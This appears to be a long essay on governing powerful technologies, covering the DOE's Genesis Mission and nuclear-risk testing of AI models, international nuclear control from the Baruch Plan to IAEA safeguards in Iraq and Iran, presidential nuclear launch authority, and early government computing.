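On 24 November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which is meant to speed up research with AI. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The department is to build a computing platform that uses federal scientific data to train AI models and create AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation*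 (2025) gives the aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American research. Power Magazine's *DOE’s ‘Genesis Mission’ Enlists AI to Double U.S. Research Productivity* reports that the platform will span all seventeen laboratories and that on 18 December the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project holds for the laboratories but not for ownership. The government owned the material, the plants and nearly all of the expertise in 1946, whereas by 2025 the most capable AI models belonged to private companies, whose cooperation the department needed.

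The companies depend on the department to assess nuclear risks. To find out whether its model could help someone build a bomb, a developer has to compare the model's answers with accurate information about weapons, most of which is secret by law. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that runs the weapons laboratories, has tested Anthropic's models for this purpose. In August 2025 the agency and Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic reported that the classifier was right 96 per cent of the time in preliminary tests. Outsiders would struggle to check the judgement of what counts as dangerous, because they lack the security clearances.

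The department therefore promotes AI through the Genesis Mission and tests models from some of the same companies for nuclear dangers. Its role is more limited than the AEC's dual mandate, because it does not license AI models and companies can decline the tests.

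## The International Atomic Energy Agency and inspection across borders

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 gave one public commission ownership of every American plant that could make enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb. Five months earlier, five advisers to the State Department had proposed much the same arrangement for the whole world. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) called for an international body that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Governments never created this body. Many proposals for governing AI take as their model the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957. The IAEA owns no mines or reactors and mainly checks what governments declare about their own.

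### A plan to own the dangerous plants

The document is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, whose committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the five advisers. The other four were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. The group began by trying to design an inspection system, but after seven weeks they all agreed that inspection alone could not provide security.

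Their main reason was that a power programme and a bomb programme share most of their steps, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to judge what its owners intended. Inspection would also need a large staff, with 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. Inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where a country's scientists worked. Good scientists would not want such a job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and might not recognise a factory that worked on an unfamiliar principle.

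The advisers therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and do all research on nuclear explosives. Countries could run small research reactors and other safer projects under licence, with fuel the Authority had treated to make it hard to use in a bomb.

Ownership by the Authority would make detection much easier. Suppose a country has twenty uranium mines. If the country is allowed to run them for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to follow the ore from each mine to its final use. If all twenty belong to the Authority, a twenty-first mine is a violation whatever its ore is for, and inspectors need only find it. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so no government could gain a large advantage by seizing those on its territory. The plan could not prevent a seizure,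 but it would give other countries some warning.

### Why the stronger design failed

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented a revised plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed keeping the Authority but letting it manage some dangerous plants without owning them. Baruch also added swift penalties for governments that broke the rules, and none of the five permanent members of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. He estimated that a government seizing one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, many delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

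The two sides also disagreed about what should happen first. Under the American plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the control system was working, so the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign geologists while the United States still had bombs. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, with no comparable system of control. The United States would then have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

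The Americans took a risk too. In the part of their report reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the advisers accepted that the plan would end the American monopoly sooner. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan could cut as much as a year from the five a capable country would need to build atomic weapons.

At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

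Softening the Baruch Plan's veto clause on punishment would probably have removed only one cause of its failure. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it, and the Soviet evidence supports this. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given the bomb up. Stalin did move somewhat on inspection. Soviet cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where he would have kept his veto. Nobody tried international ownership, so the plan's failure is little evidence of whether it would have worked.

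Aviation had a similar history. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) recounts how British and American internationalists wanted to put aircraft under international control in the 1930s and 1940s, but ended up with much more modest oversight. Governments were apparently unwilling to hand over any technology that mattered so much in war, including the atomic bomb.

### The agency of 1957

President Eisenhower proposed a new agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. By then the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, so the United States could no longer offer to give up a monopoly. Eisenhower suggested that governments contribute uranium to an international bank, which would supply peaceful projects. The agency survived even though the bank never became important.

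The IAEA's early powers were narrow. Its safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections used to check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Under the founding statute, as quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, they applied to material, equipment and information that the agency had supplied or that came under its supervision. A government could ask the agency to cover other plants, but one that built a reactor by itself and fuelled it with its own uranium did not have to accept safeguards on it.

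The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, closed most of this gap. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. A serious breach of safeguards could now also violate the treaty.

The statute requires the agency to promote nuclear energy as well as control it, much as American law required of the Atomic Energy Commission. The advisers of 1946 had wanted this combination because they thought only people who developed the technology would understand it well enough to detect misuse. By 1957 promotion was more a way to persuade governments to join, since a country that accepted inspectors could expect training, equipment and advice in return. The agency's conflict of interest is milder than the Commission's was, because the agency neither sells nor licenses reactors. But it has given technical help to countries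 whose intentions it later doubted, and in 2007 its Board of Governors cut back aid projects in Iran for that reason.

### From declaration to the Board

In a country without nuclear weapons, safeguards normally work in five steps:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant that handles it.
2. Plant operators measure the material that enters, leaves and stays in each plant, and the government sends the accounts to the agency.
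3. The agency puts seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms, so that it can tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.
4. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, check seals and take samples for analysis.
5. The agency's staff assess the results for the whole country, and the director general reports serious problems to the Board, on which 35 governments sit. The Board can declare that a country has broken its agreement and refer it to the Security Council.

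The first four steps all concern detection. The Board decides whether a country has complied, but it can do little to enforce compliance beyond ending the agency's own help. The Security Council decides on sanctions or force, and the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies there.

The agency's goals for detection depend on the material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone could make one bomb, allowing for losses along the way. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives these goals:

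| Material | Significant quantity | Time to detect a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | The same amounts | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The times are longer for material that needs more work before it can be used in a bomb. The agency may also allow more time in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

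### What the accounts cannot settle

Counting works well at a power station, where the fuel comes in numbered assemblies. It is much harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. Suppose such a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 580 kg. The accounts are 20 kg short, enough for two bombs. Accountants call this difference "material unaccounted for".

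If the overall measurement uncertainty is 1 per cent of the year's 8,000 kg, the standard error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Measurement error could then easily produce an apparent shortfall of 20 kg even if nobody had taken anything.

The agency could raise an alarm only when the shortfall is large. If it accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it has to set the threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. For a 95 per cent chance of crossing that threshold, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

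smallest reliably detectable loss = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is enough for more than thirty bombs. If someone took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. Lyman cites a similar calculation for the Rokkasho plant in Japan, which Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1990. Miller's calculation gave 246 kg.

More frequent checks help only up to a point. If the plant closed its accounts every month, each balance would cover about 667 kg, and with the same 1 per cent uncertainty the smallest reliably detectable loss would be about 22 kg. A thief could still take a smaller amount every month. To detect the loss of 8 kg over a full year, the plant would need to reduce its uncertainty to about 0.03 per cent.

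Large discrepancies have occurred. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the shortfall had grown to about 69 kg by 1994, mostly because plutonium powder stuck to the equipment. The agency wanted the operator to cut open the equipment and measure the powder directly, but the operator resisted until a campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and in 1996 announced that the shortfall was below 10 kg. At the reprocessing plant on the same site, Japan admitted in 2003 to a cumulative difference of 206 kg, and a few months later said it could explain all but 59 kg.

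At the Thorp plant in Sellafield, England, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The pipe had been leaking for about eight months when the accounting staff gave the first warning in March 2005. The plant's operator had claimed in 2001 that it could track material almost in real time.

None of these cases involved a known diversion, and a thief would have to get past cameras, seals and radiation monitors as well as the material accounting. Lyman, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives these other measures less weight than the agency does. They make theft harder, but their effect is hard to measure in kilograms. When the accounts don't balance, the agency therefore has to rely partly on its judgement of the plant's other defences and of the government's good faith.

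### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check reactor fuel. Iraq's accounts of its nuclear material were mostly in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave the agency the right to search anywhere in the country. Within months, inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no routine access to.

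One method used powerful magnets to separate uranium isotopes, as the Manhattan Project had. The advisers of 1946 had worried that inspectors would miss a factory that used an unknown principle, but this principle had been public for decades. The agency had missed the programme because its routine inspections covered only declared material. Its agreements allowed special inspections elsewhere, but it had never used one to search an undeclared site. When it tried to do so in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

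In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its safeguards agreement. A country that does so must also tell the agency about its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium or plutonium too small to see. More than 140 countries now have a protocol in force.

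The Additional Protocol transformed the agency by expanding what it could find out. Better instruments helped, but the magnets and centrifuges used to enrich uranium were already old technology by 1991. Governments agreed to the change because the Gulf War had exposed a secret Iraqi nuclear program that ordinary inspections had missed. Lyman notes that the agency's head of safeguards conceded that even the new powers could not guarantee that inspectors would find every secret site.

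### Iran without inspectors

In Iran the agency has lost track of material it had measured. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 the country had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, though Iran would probably enrich it further before making a bomb.

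On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, reports that inspectors have still not seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is.

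The agency withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025. Some had returned to undamaged sites by November, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. On 20 November the Board demanded that Iran provide information without delay about its uranium and the bombed sites. Radio Farda's *تصویب قطعنامهٔ آژانس؛ «ایران درباره ذخایر اورانیوم و تأسیسات هستهایش گزارش دهد»* gives the vote as 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions.

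A second war began on 28 February 2026, and since then inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr power station. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In November the agency reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This reflects missing information and is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. But the agency aims to detect diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, and it had not verified Iran's stock for about a year and a half.

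Governments disagree about whether Iran may keep inspectors out. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's Board that a country cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. The day before, Iran, Russia and China had told the same meeting that full inspections could resume only once the attacks and threats ended and Iran received guarantees against new ones. The treaty supports the Western governments' position, but inspectors need safe access to a site. Before the strikes, the agency knew the size of Iran's enriched uranium stock almost to the kilogram. The strikes damaged the plants and also deprived the agency of much of what it knew about the uranium.

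### How far sovereignty changed

International accounting for dangerous goods began before nuclear weapons existed. By the end of the 1920s, a League of Nations board was collecting governments' figures on opium and other drugs, and could ask a country to explain why it was stockpiling more than it needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency added regular visits by foreign officials to factories and laboratories in countries that had not been defeated in war.

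Yeni Safak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in a year and worked at over 1,400 facilities, and that the agency drew conclusions for 179 countries. That is an average of about ten days per facility. The advisers of 1946 wanted 300 inspectors at a single diffusion plant. If each had worked 230 days a year, they would have spent nearly five times as many days at that plant as the agency's inspectors spent at all facilities combined. Cameras and seals make up part of the difference.

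Inspection has worked better than the advisers of 1946 expected. They thought a system of this kind had no chance of success, but eighty years later only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and nobody has shown that any of them secretly took the material from a plant under the agency's inspection. Alliances, cost and export controls also kept the number down, however, and a country that wants a bomb can avoid inspected plants, as Iraq tried to do.

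Even so, inspectors can enter a country only if its government agrees. The government can reject individual inspectors, as Iran did with several of the most experienced in 2023, and it can leave the treaty with three months' notice. Governments without nuclear weapons have accepted a lasting change in what outsiders may know about their nuclear industries, but they can still withdraw their consent if they accept the political consequences.

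The countries with nuclear weapons gave up much less. The treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states and lets those five choose which civil plants to open to inspection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. According to *Nonproliferation, Safeguards, and Export Controls*, all eight countries made their bomb material in military plants without safeguards. North Korea, the ninth, expelled the agency's inspectors.

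Inspection is more equal under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. All members, including the United States and Russia, follow the same rules and must destroy their stocks while inspectors watch. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Governments have a reason to want inspection when a weapon is dangerous, but the rules differ between treaties because of what the most powerful governments were willing to give up.

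## Nuclear weapons and the power to start a war

Each nuclear-armed state decides for itself who may order a nuclear strike. In the United States, the president can give the order alone. The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief but gives Congress the power to declare war. An early draft gave Congress the power to "make" war, but in 1787 James Madison and Elbridge Gerry proposed "declare" instead, so that a president could repel a sudden attack without waiting for a vote.

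Presidents have never needed a vote in Congress to respond to an attack, and a missile attack may leave only minutes to decide. But a president can also decide alone to use nuclear weapons first, even though there is usually no such deadline.

### Truman takes the decision from the generals

General Leslie Groves drafted the order to bomb Hiroshima, and Army chief of staff George Marshall and the secretary of war approved it, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025). Under the order, the air force was to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. President Truman did not directly order the bombing, and Groves later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference".

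On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." Japan had offered to surrender that morning, and Truman told his cabinet that he could not bear to kill another 100,000 people. Truman's order took the decision to use the bomb away from soldiers and the secretary of war, but it took no power from Congress, which had declared war on Japan in 1941.

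The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president direct the new Atomic Energy Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The London Review of Books' *Bomb Power* describes this as giving the president unsupervised authority over the bomb. Knight-Boyle interprets it more narrowly, because the Act did not require the president's approval for each use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) bases the authority on the president's role as commander-in-chief.

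The explicit rule that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons dates from 1948. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the defence secretary wanted the military to hold the bombs, which had no locks at the time. Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. That September the National Security Council adopted the rule in a paper, NSC-30.

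The bomb's destructive power explains Truman's rule on its use better than a shortage of time does. He wanted to stop generals from using it too readily. The United States had 13 bombs in 1947, and its bomber command expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war, long enough for Congress to debate and vote.

Truman also refused to share the decision with allies, although the United States had done so during the war. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither Britain nor the United States could use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent, and in July 1945 Britain consented to its use against Japan. The arrangement lapsed after the war. When Prime Minister Clement Attlee asked for a written promise of consultation in 1950, Truman said only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. In 1962 the United States and Britain told their NATO allies that they intended to consult them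 "if time permits".

### Advance orders and ten-minute decisions

By 1957 American bombers could go to war in about two hours, and Soviet bombers could reach the United States. President Eisenhower asked his advisers to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy aircraft about to attack. The commander, like an envoy before the telegraph, might not have time to consult Washington.

Eisenhower responded by authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, a practice called predelegation. In April 1956 he let air defence forces use them against bombers attacking American territory. According to the National Security Archive, instructions he approved in 1959 extended this authority to cases such as a sudden Soviet attack on major American forces in Europe, if commanders could not reach the president in time. A 1957 draft limited commanders to military targets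 and to the fewest and smallest weapons necessary, according to the summary in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*.

Presidents gradually decided that it was too dangerous to let commanders use nuclear weapons without a direct presidential order. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a commander who could not reach him might start a nuclear war on his own. Until 1968, standing orders also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson revised the orders after all the advisers at a meeting urged him to.

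As the time for decisions shrank, presidents first delegated authority to commanders. Locks on the weapons, early-warning systems and more reliable communications later allowed presidents to take it back. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal advance authority ended in 1992. But *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, published in the Los Angeles Times in 1998, cited sources who said some elements of advance authority still existed. The government keeps most of the details secret.

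A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. American satellites would detect the launch almost at once, and ground radars could track the missile after about ten minutes. By the time officers had assessed the warning and reached the president, he would have less than ten minutes to decide. The command centre could send his order in about a minute. Crews could launch land-based missiles two minutes after receiving it, and nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

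Congress cannot act that fast. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, Congress voted almost unanimously the next day to declare war, and President Roosevelt signed the declaration about 27 hours after the attack began.

However, the ten-minute limit comes partly from a strategy of firing the land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. The president could instead wait to see whether the attack was real, because American submarines at sea would probably survive. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and the policy analyst Tom Collina argue that deterrence does not require an immediate response, and they want to end the option of launching on a warning. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, objects that missile guidance systems often fail when crews restart them. He adds that if both sides took their missiles off alert, they would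 race to restore them in a crisis, and whoever finished first might be tempted to strike.

A president who wants to strike first can use the same system. Officers have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order, and Robert Kehler, a former head of the command that runs US nuclear forces, expects that they would question a launch order that came without warning of an attack. Weaver worries more about a president who is "erratic in a war", when a nuclear strike is easier to justify legally. Officials have twice tried to add an informal check, though they had no authority to stop a launch. Defence Secretary James Schlesinger told officers in 1974 to consult him or the secretary of state about any launch order from President Nixon, and General Mark Milley asked officers to call him about any such order in the last days of Donald Trump's first term.

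### Wills and the remade presidency

Garry Wills (2010), in *Bomb Power*, traces a stronger presidency to the bomb as well as lasting secrecy. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. The bomb gave one person the power to destroy whole countries.
2. Because that power had to be ready at every moment, the government kept its wartime habits of command in peacetime.
3. Presidents who could order a nuclear strike alone came to start ordinary wars alone, and Congress let them.
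4. The bomb therefore altered the Constitution in practice, though nobody amended it.

The first step describes the practice correctly, and the Cold War is good evidence for the second. The third is much weaker. In a review of *Bomb Power*, Powers (2010) lists Korea, Vietnam, the Persian Gulf and Iraq as wars that presidents entered on their own authority. But Congress passed resolutions authorising force in Vietnam in 1964, in the Gulf in 1991 and in Iraq in 2002. Korea fits best, since Truman never asked Congress to authorise the war and about 36,000 Americans died in it.

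Presidents had also fought without declarations of war long before 1945. The United States fought France at sea from 1798 to 1800 under ordinary statutes. President McKinley sent troops to China in 1900 without asking Congress, and American marines occupied Haiti from 1915 to 1934. In September 1941 Roosevelt ordered the navy to fire on German submarines, three months before Congress declared war. The change after 1945 was in scale, since none of these earlier operations was nearly as large as the Korean War.

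The bomb is only one possible reason for that change. In 1939 the American army had fewer than 200,000 soldiers, so a president who wanted to fight a large war first needed Congress to raise and pay for a larger one. During the Cold War the country kept millions of people in uniform and stationed many of them near likely battlefields. Truman could also cite the United Nations Security Council, which had called on members to defend South Korea. Formal declarations of war became rare after 1945 even among countries without nuclear weapons, partly because the United Nations Charter outlawed most wars.

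In another review, *Bomb Power*, Coffey accuses Wills of explaining everything by a single cause, and quotes Alexander Hamilton's remark from the 1780s that war by its nature strengthens the executive against the legislature. Roosevelt had also greatly enlarged the presidency before the bomb existed, during the Depression, and set up the Executive Office of the President in 1939. Wills's narrower claim about nuclear war holds up better than his account of the whole presidency. Perkovich (2010), in *Book Review*, accepts that the bomb poses a profound constitutional problem but thinks the end of the Cold War left room for a more deliberative process.

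### Scarry's two brakes and Dahl's guardians

In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that the Constitution requires the consent of both Congress, through a vote of each house, and the people who would carry the weapons before the country goes to war. She reads the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, as a way of spreading military power through the population. According to Publishers Weekly's review, *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, she calls weapons that let one person or a few people kill millions "out-of-ratio weapons". Such weapons bypass both forms of consent, and Scarry told Harvard Magazine in *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) that they are "utterly incompatible with governance".

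The law review article *Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1982) points out that Congress's power to declare war limits a president's first use of any weapon, and has no special significance for nuclear ones. *Absolute power*, Business Standard's review of Scarry's book, adds that Congress gave up most of its power over war long ago. The bomb therefore made the consequences of this constitutional problem far worse, but did not create it.

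Her second brake rests on a doubtful reading of the law. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bomb Control* finds it less convincing because the founders were thinking of rifles and cannon. But it describes well how many people different weapons require. A president who wanted to fight in Korea needed hundreds of thousands of people to go. A squadron of fifty American land-based missiles is controlled by five crews of two officers, and any two crews can launch them all, even if the other six officers refuse.

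The political scientist Robert Dahl was concerned more with expertise than with speed. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he contrasted democracy with guardianship, or rule by a small group who claim the knowledge and virtue to find the public good. The complexity of public affairs makes guardians attractive, and Dahl thought Americans had in effect handed nuclear decisions to them. He objected that deciding when to risk millions of lives is partly a moral judgement, and that technical experts are no better qualified than other citizens to make it. As early as 1953, in an essay excerpted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), he had written that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" in atomic energy policy.

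Nuclear planning fits his description well. Officials turn a president's general guidance into targets and then into a book of strike options. President Carter complained that the book was too complicated for a quick decision, so planners simplified it. A later military aide compared the result to a "Denny's breakfast menu". Presidents can ask for something else, but there may be no time to prepare a large new strike. CSIS's *A Sobering Duty* found that most presidents were horrified when they saw the existing plans. Even a president with a week to decide would depend heavily on what the planners had prepared. But the bomb is an extreme case of guardianship rather than its origin, since governments also rely on experts to set interest rates and approve medicines.

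### Who decides in other nuclear states

Some nuclear states give the decision to use nuclear weapons to a group, so the weapon itself does not require a single decider. France gives the decision to its president, and Britain gives it to its prime minister, who also writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. In 2003, India gave the decision to a political council under its prime minister, and Pakistan has a command authority of ministers and military chiefs. In Russia, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff have nuclear briefcases like the president's, but outsiders disagree about whether the president needs their agreement.

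For decades China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate only after an attack had landed, so its leaders did not need to decide within minutes whether to launch. The Pentagon has since reported that China is moving towards launching on warning of an incoming attack. China's earlier approach suggests that a country can have long-range missiles for decades without organising its government around a ten-minute decision.

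None of these countries requires its legislature to approve a nuclear strike, which is fairly good evidence that nuclear weapons favour executives, though not always a single person. Their effect also depends heavily on who already held the power to declare war. In Britain, that power legally belonged to the Crown and its ministers and had never belonged to Parliament, so Parliament did not lose it because of nuclear weapons.

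van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, separates the limits on democracy that come from the weapons themselves from those that come from beliefs about strategy. She concludes that different strategies can reduce the conflict with democracy, but that none reduces it enough.

### Proposals for a second approval

In November 2017 a congressional committee considered limits on the president's nuclear authority for the first time in over forty years, according to DiPippa, in *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution*. The main proposals since then differ in who would have to agree:

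| Proposal | Extra step before a first strike |
|---|---|
| Markey–Lieu bill, reintroduced in January 2025 | Congress declares war and expressly authorises the strike |
| Peters bill, May 2025 | The secretary of defense certifies to Congress that the order is valid and legal |
| Plan by Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, 2017 | The secretary of defense certifies that the order is genuine, and the attorney general that it is legal |

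The Markey–Lieu bill would cut off money for first-use nuclear strikes. Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* quotes the bill's definition, under which a strike counts as first use unless the defense secretary and the country's top military officer have confirmed a nuclear strike on the United States or its allies. Read literally, that definition might also forbid a launch while enemy warheads are still in the air.

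Critics at a CSIS discussion feared that shared authority over nuclear weapons would delay a response to an imminent attack and make American threats less credible. The objection about delay is weak against a rule that covers only first strikes, because such a rule is meant to slow the decision. The objection about credibility is stronger, because some allies rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first if they are losing a conventional war.

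Knight-Boyle also argues that a law limiting how the commander-in-chief fights a war already under way may be unconstitutional, and that it is undemocratic to give unelected officials a veto over an elected president. She thinks a defense secretary is unlikely to resist the president who appointed him. The second official might also be dead or out of reach during an attack, though that would not matter if the rule covered only first strikes. Betts and Waxman address a different worry, that the present system relies on officers to disobey orders without clear legal backing. Under their plan, an officer could refuse an order that arrived without the certificates.

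She concludes that the president's sole authority may be the best available system as long as nuclear weapons exist. In a 2023 poll, 61 per cent of Americans said they were uncomfortable with it.

The war with Iran has made the question of who can launch nuclear weapons urgent. On 7 April 2026, President Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". The Los Angeles Times' *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) called for a law requiring the president to consult congressional leaders before first use, except in a declared war or when a nuclear attack is imminent. In July, Finucane and Bridgeman argued in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026) that Trump had defied Congress over the war itself. If they are right, a president might also defy a law on nuclear first use, although the law would at least give officers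 a clear reason to refuse a launch order that violated it.

None of the proposals has become law. The Markey–Lieu bill has 26 co-sponsors in the House and seven in the Senate but has had no hearings, according to Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the Senate also failed to pass a resolution challenging the president's war powers in Iran, and that Congress adjourned at the end of September until after the midterm elections. By 1 November, more than 200 organisations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Kyrylenko 2026, *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*).

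## Computers in public administration

Unlike nuclear weapons, which gave very few people control over one enormous decision, computers changed how governments make millions of small decisions, such as whether a student gets a grant or how much pension a retired worker has earned. Governments began to mechanise this work long before anyone built an electronic computer.

### Punched cards, pensions and mainframes

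The United States Census Office took most of the 1880s to tabulate the 1880 census. Clerks made tally marks on paper, and counting a new combination, such as foreign-born carpenters in Ohio, could mean going through the returns again. Herman Hollerith, an engineer who had worked on that census, recorded each person on a card, using the positions of punched holes to represent age, sex, birthplace and occupation. An operator pressed a set of pins onto the card. Where there was a hole, a pin passed through into a cup of mercury and completed an electric circuit, which advanced a dial by one. By wiring circuits together, the office could count people with a particular combination of characteristics.

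In 1889 the US Census Office tested three tabulation methods on about 10,500 returns from St Louis. Clerks using Hollerith's method took 72 hours to punch the cards and five and a half hours to tabulate them. Clerks using the two rival hand-sorting methods took 111 and 144 hours to copy the returns and about 45 and 55 hours to tabulate them. The 1890 census still cost about twice as much as the one before, partly because the office used the machines to produce many more tables.

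Punched cards changed what the census could find out and whom it depended on, but they had little to do with the Census Bureau's legal powers. Hollerith rented out the machines that processed them, and after a dispute over his charges the Bureau developed its own for the 1910 census.

The Social Security Act of 1935 required far more record-keeping. It tied a worker's pension to wages earned over a whole career, so the federal government had to open accounts for about 26 million people. IBM, which had grown out of Hollerith's company, built a machine called a collator that merged two sorted decks of cards so clerks could match the wages employers reported to the right accounts. The agency bought its first electronic computer in the mid-1950s.

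National pensions did not depend on these machines. Germany had paid contributory pensions since 1891, and its workers proved their contributions with stamps on a card. Britain ran national insurance in much the same way from 1912. The machines probably affected how American pensions were designed more than whether they existed, since a stamp shows that someone paid for a week in one of a few wage classes, while a punched card can record the exact wage.

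In *The Government Machine*, the historian Jon Agar (2003) traces the origins of government computing earlier still. In 1854 Sir Charles Trevelyan, the senior official at the British Treasury, and Sir Stafford Northcote proposed separating civil servants who did intellectual work from those who did "mechanical" work such as copying. People came to describe the whole civil service as a machine. Agar credits the later arrival of real machines to "expert movements", groups such as statisticians who drew their authority from expertise and wanted more control over what the state did. He calls the general-purpose computer "the apotheosis of the civil servant". A review in Times Higher Education, *A Big Brother's dream machine* (2004), praised him for placing the computer within the government's long effort to make its work routine.

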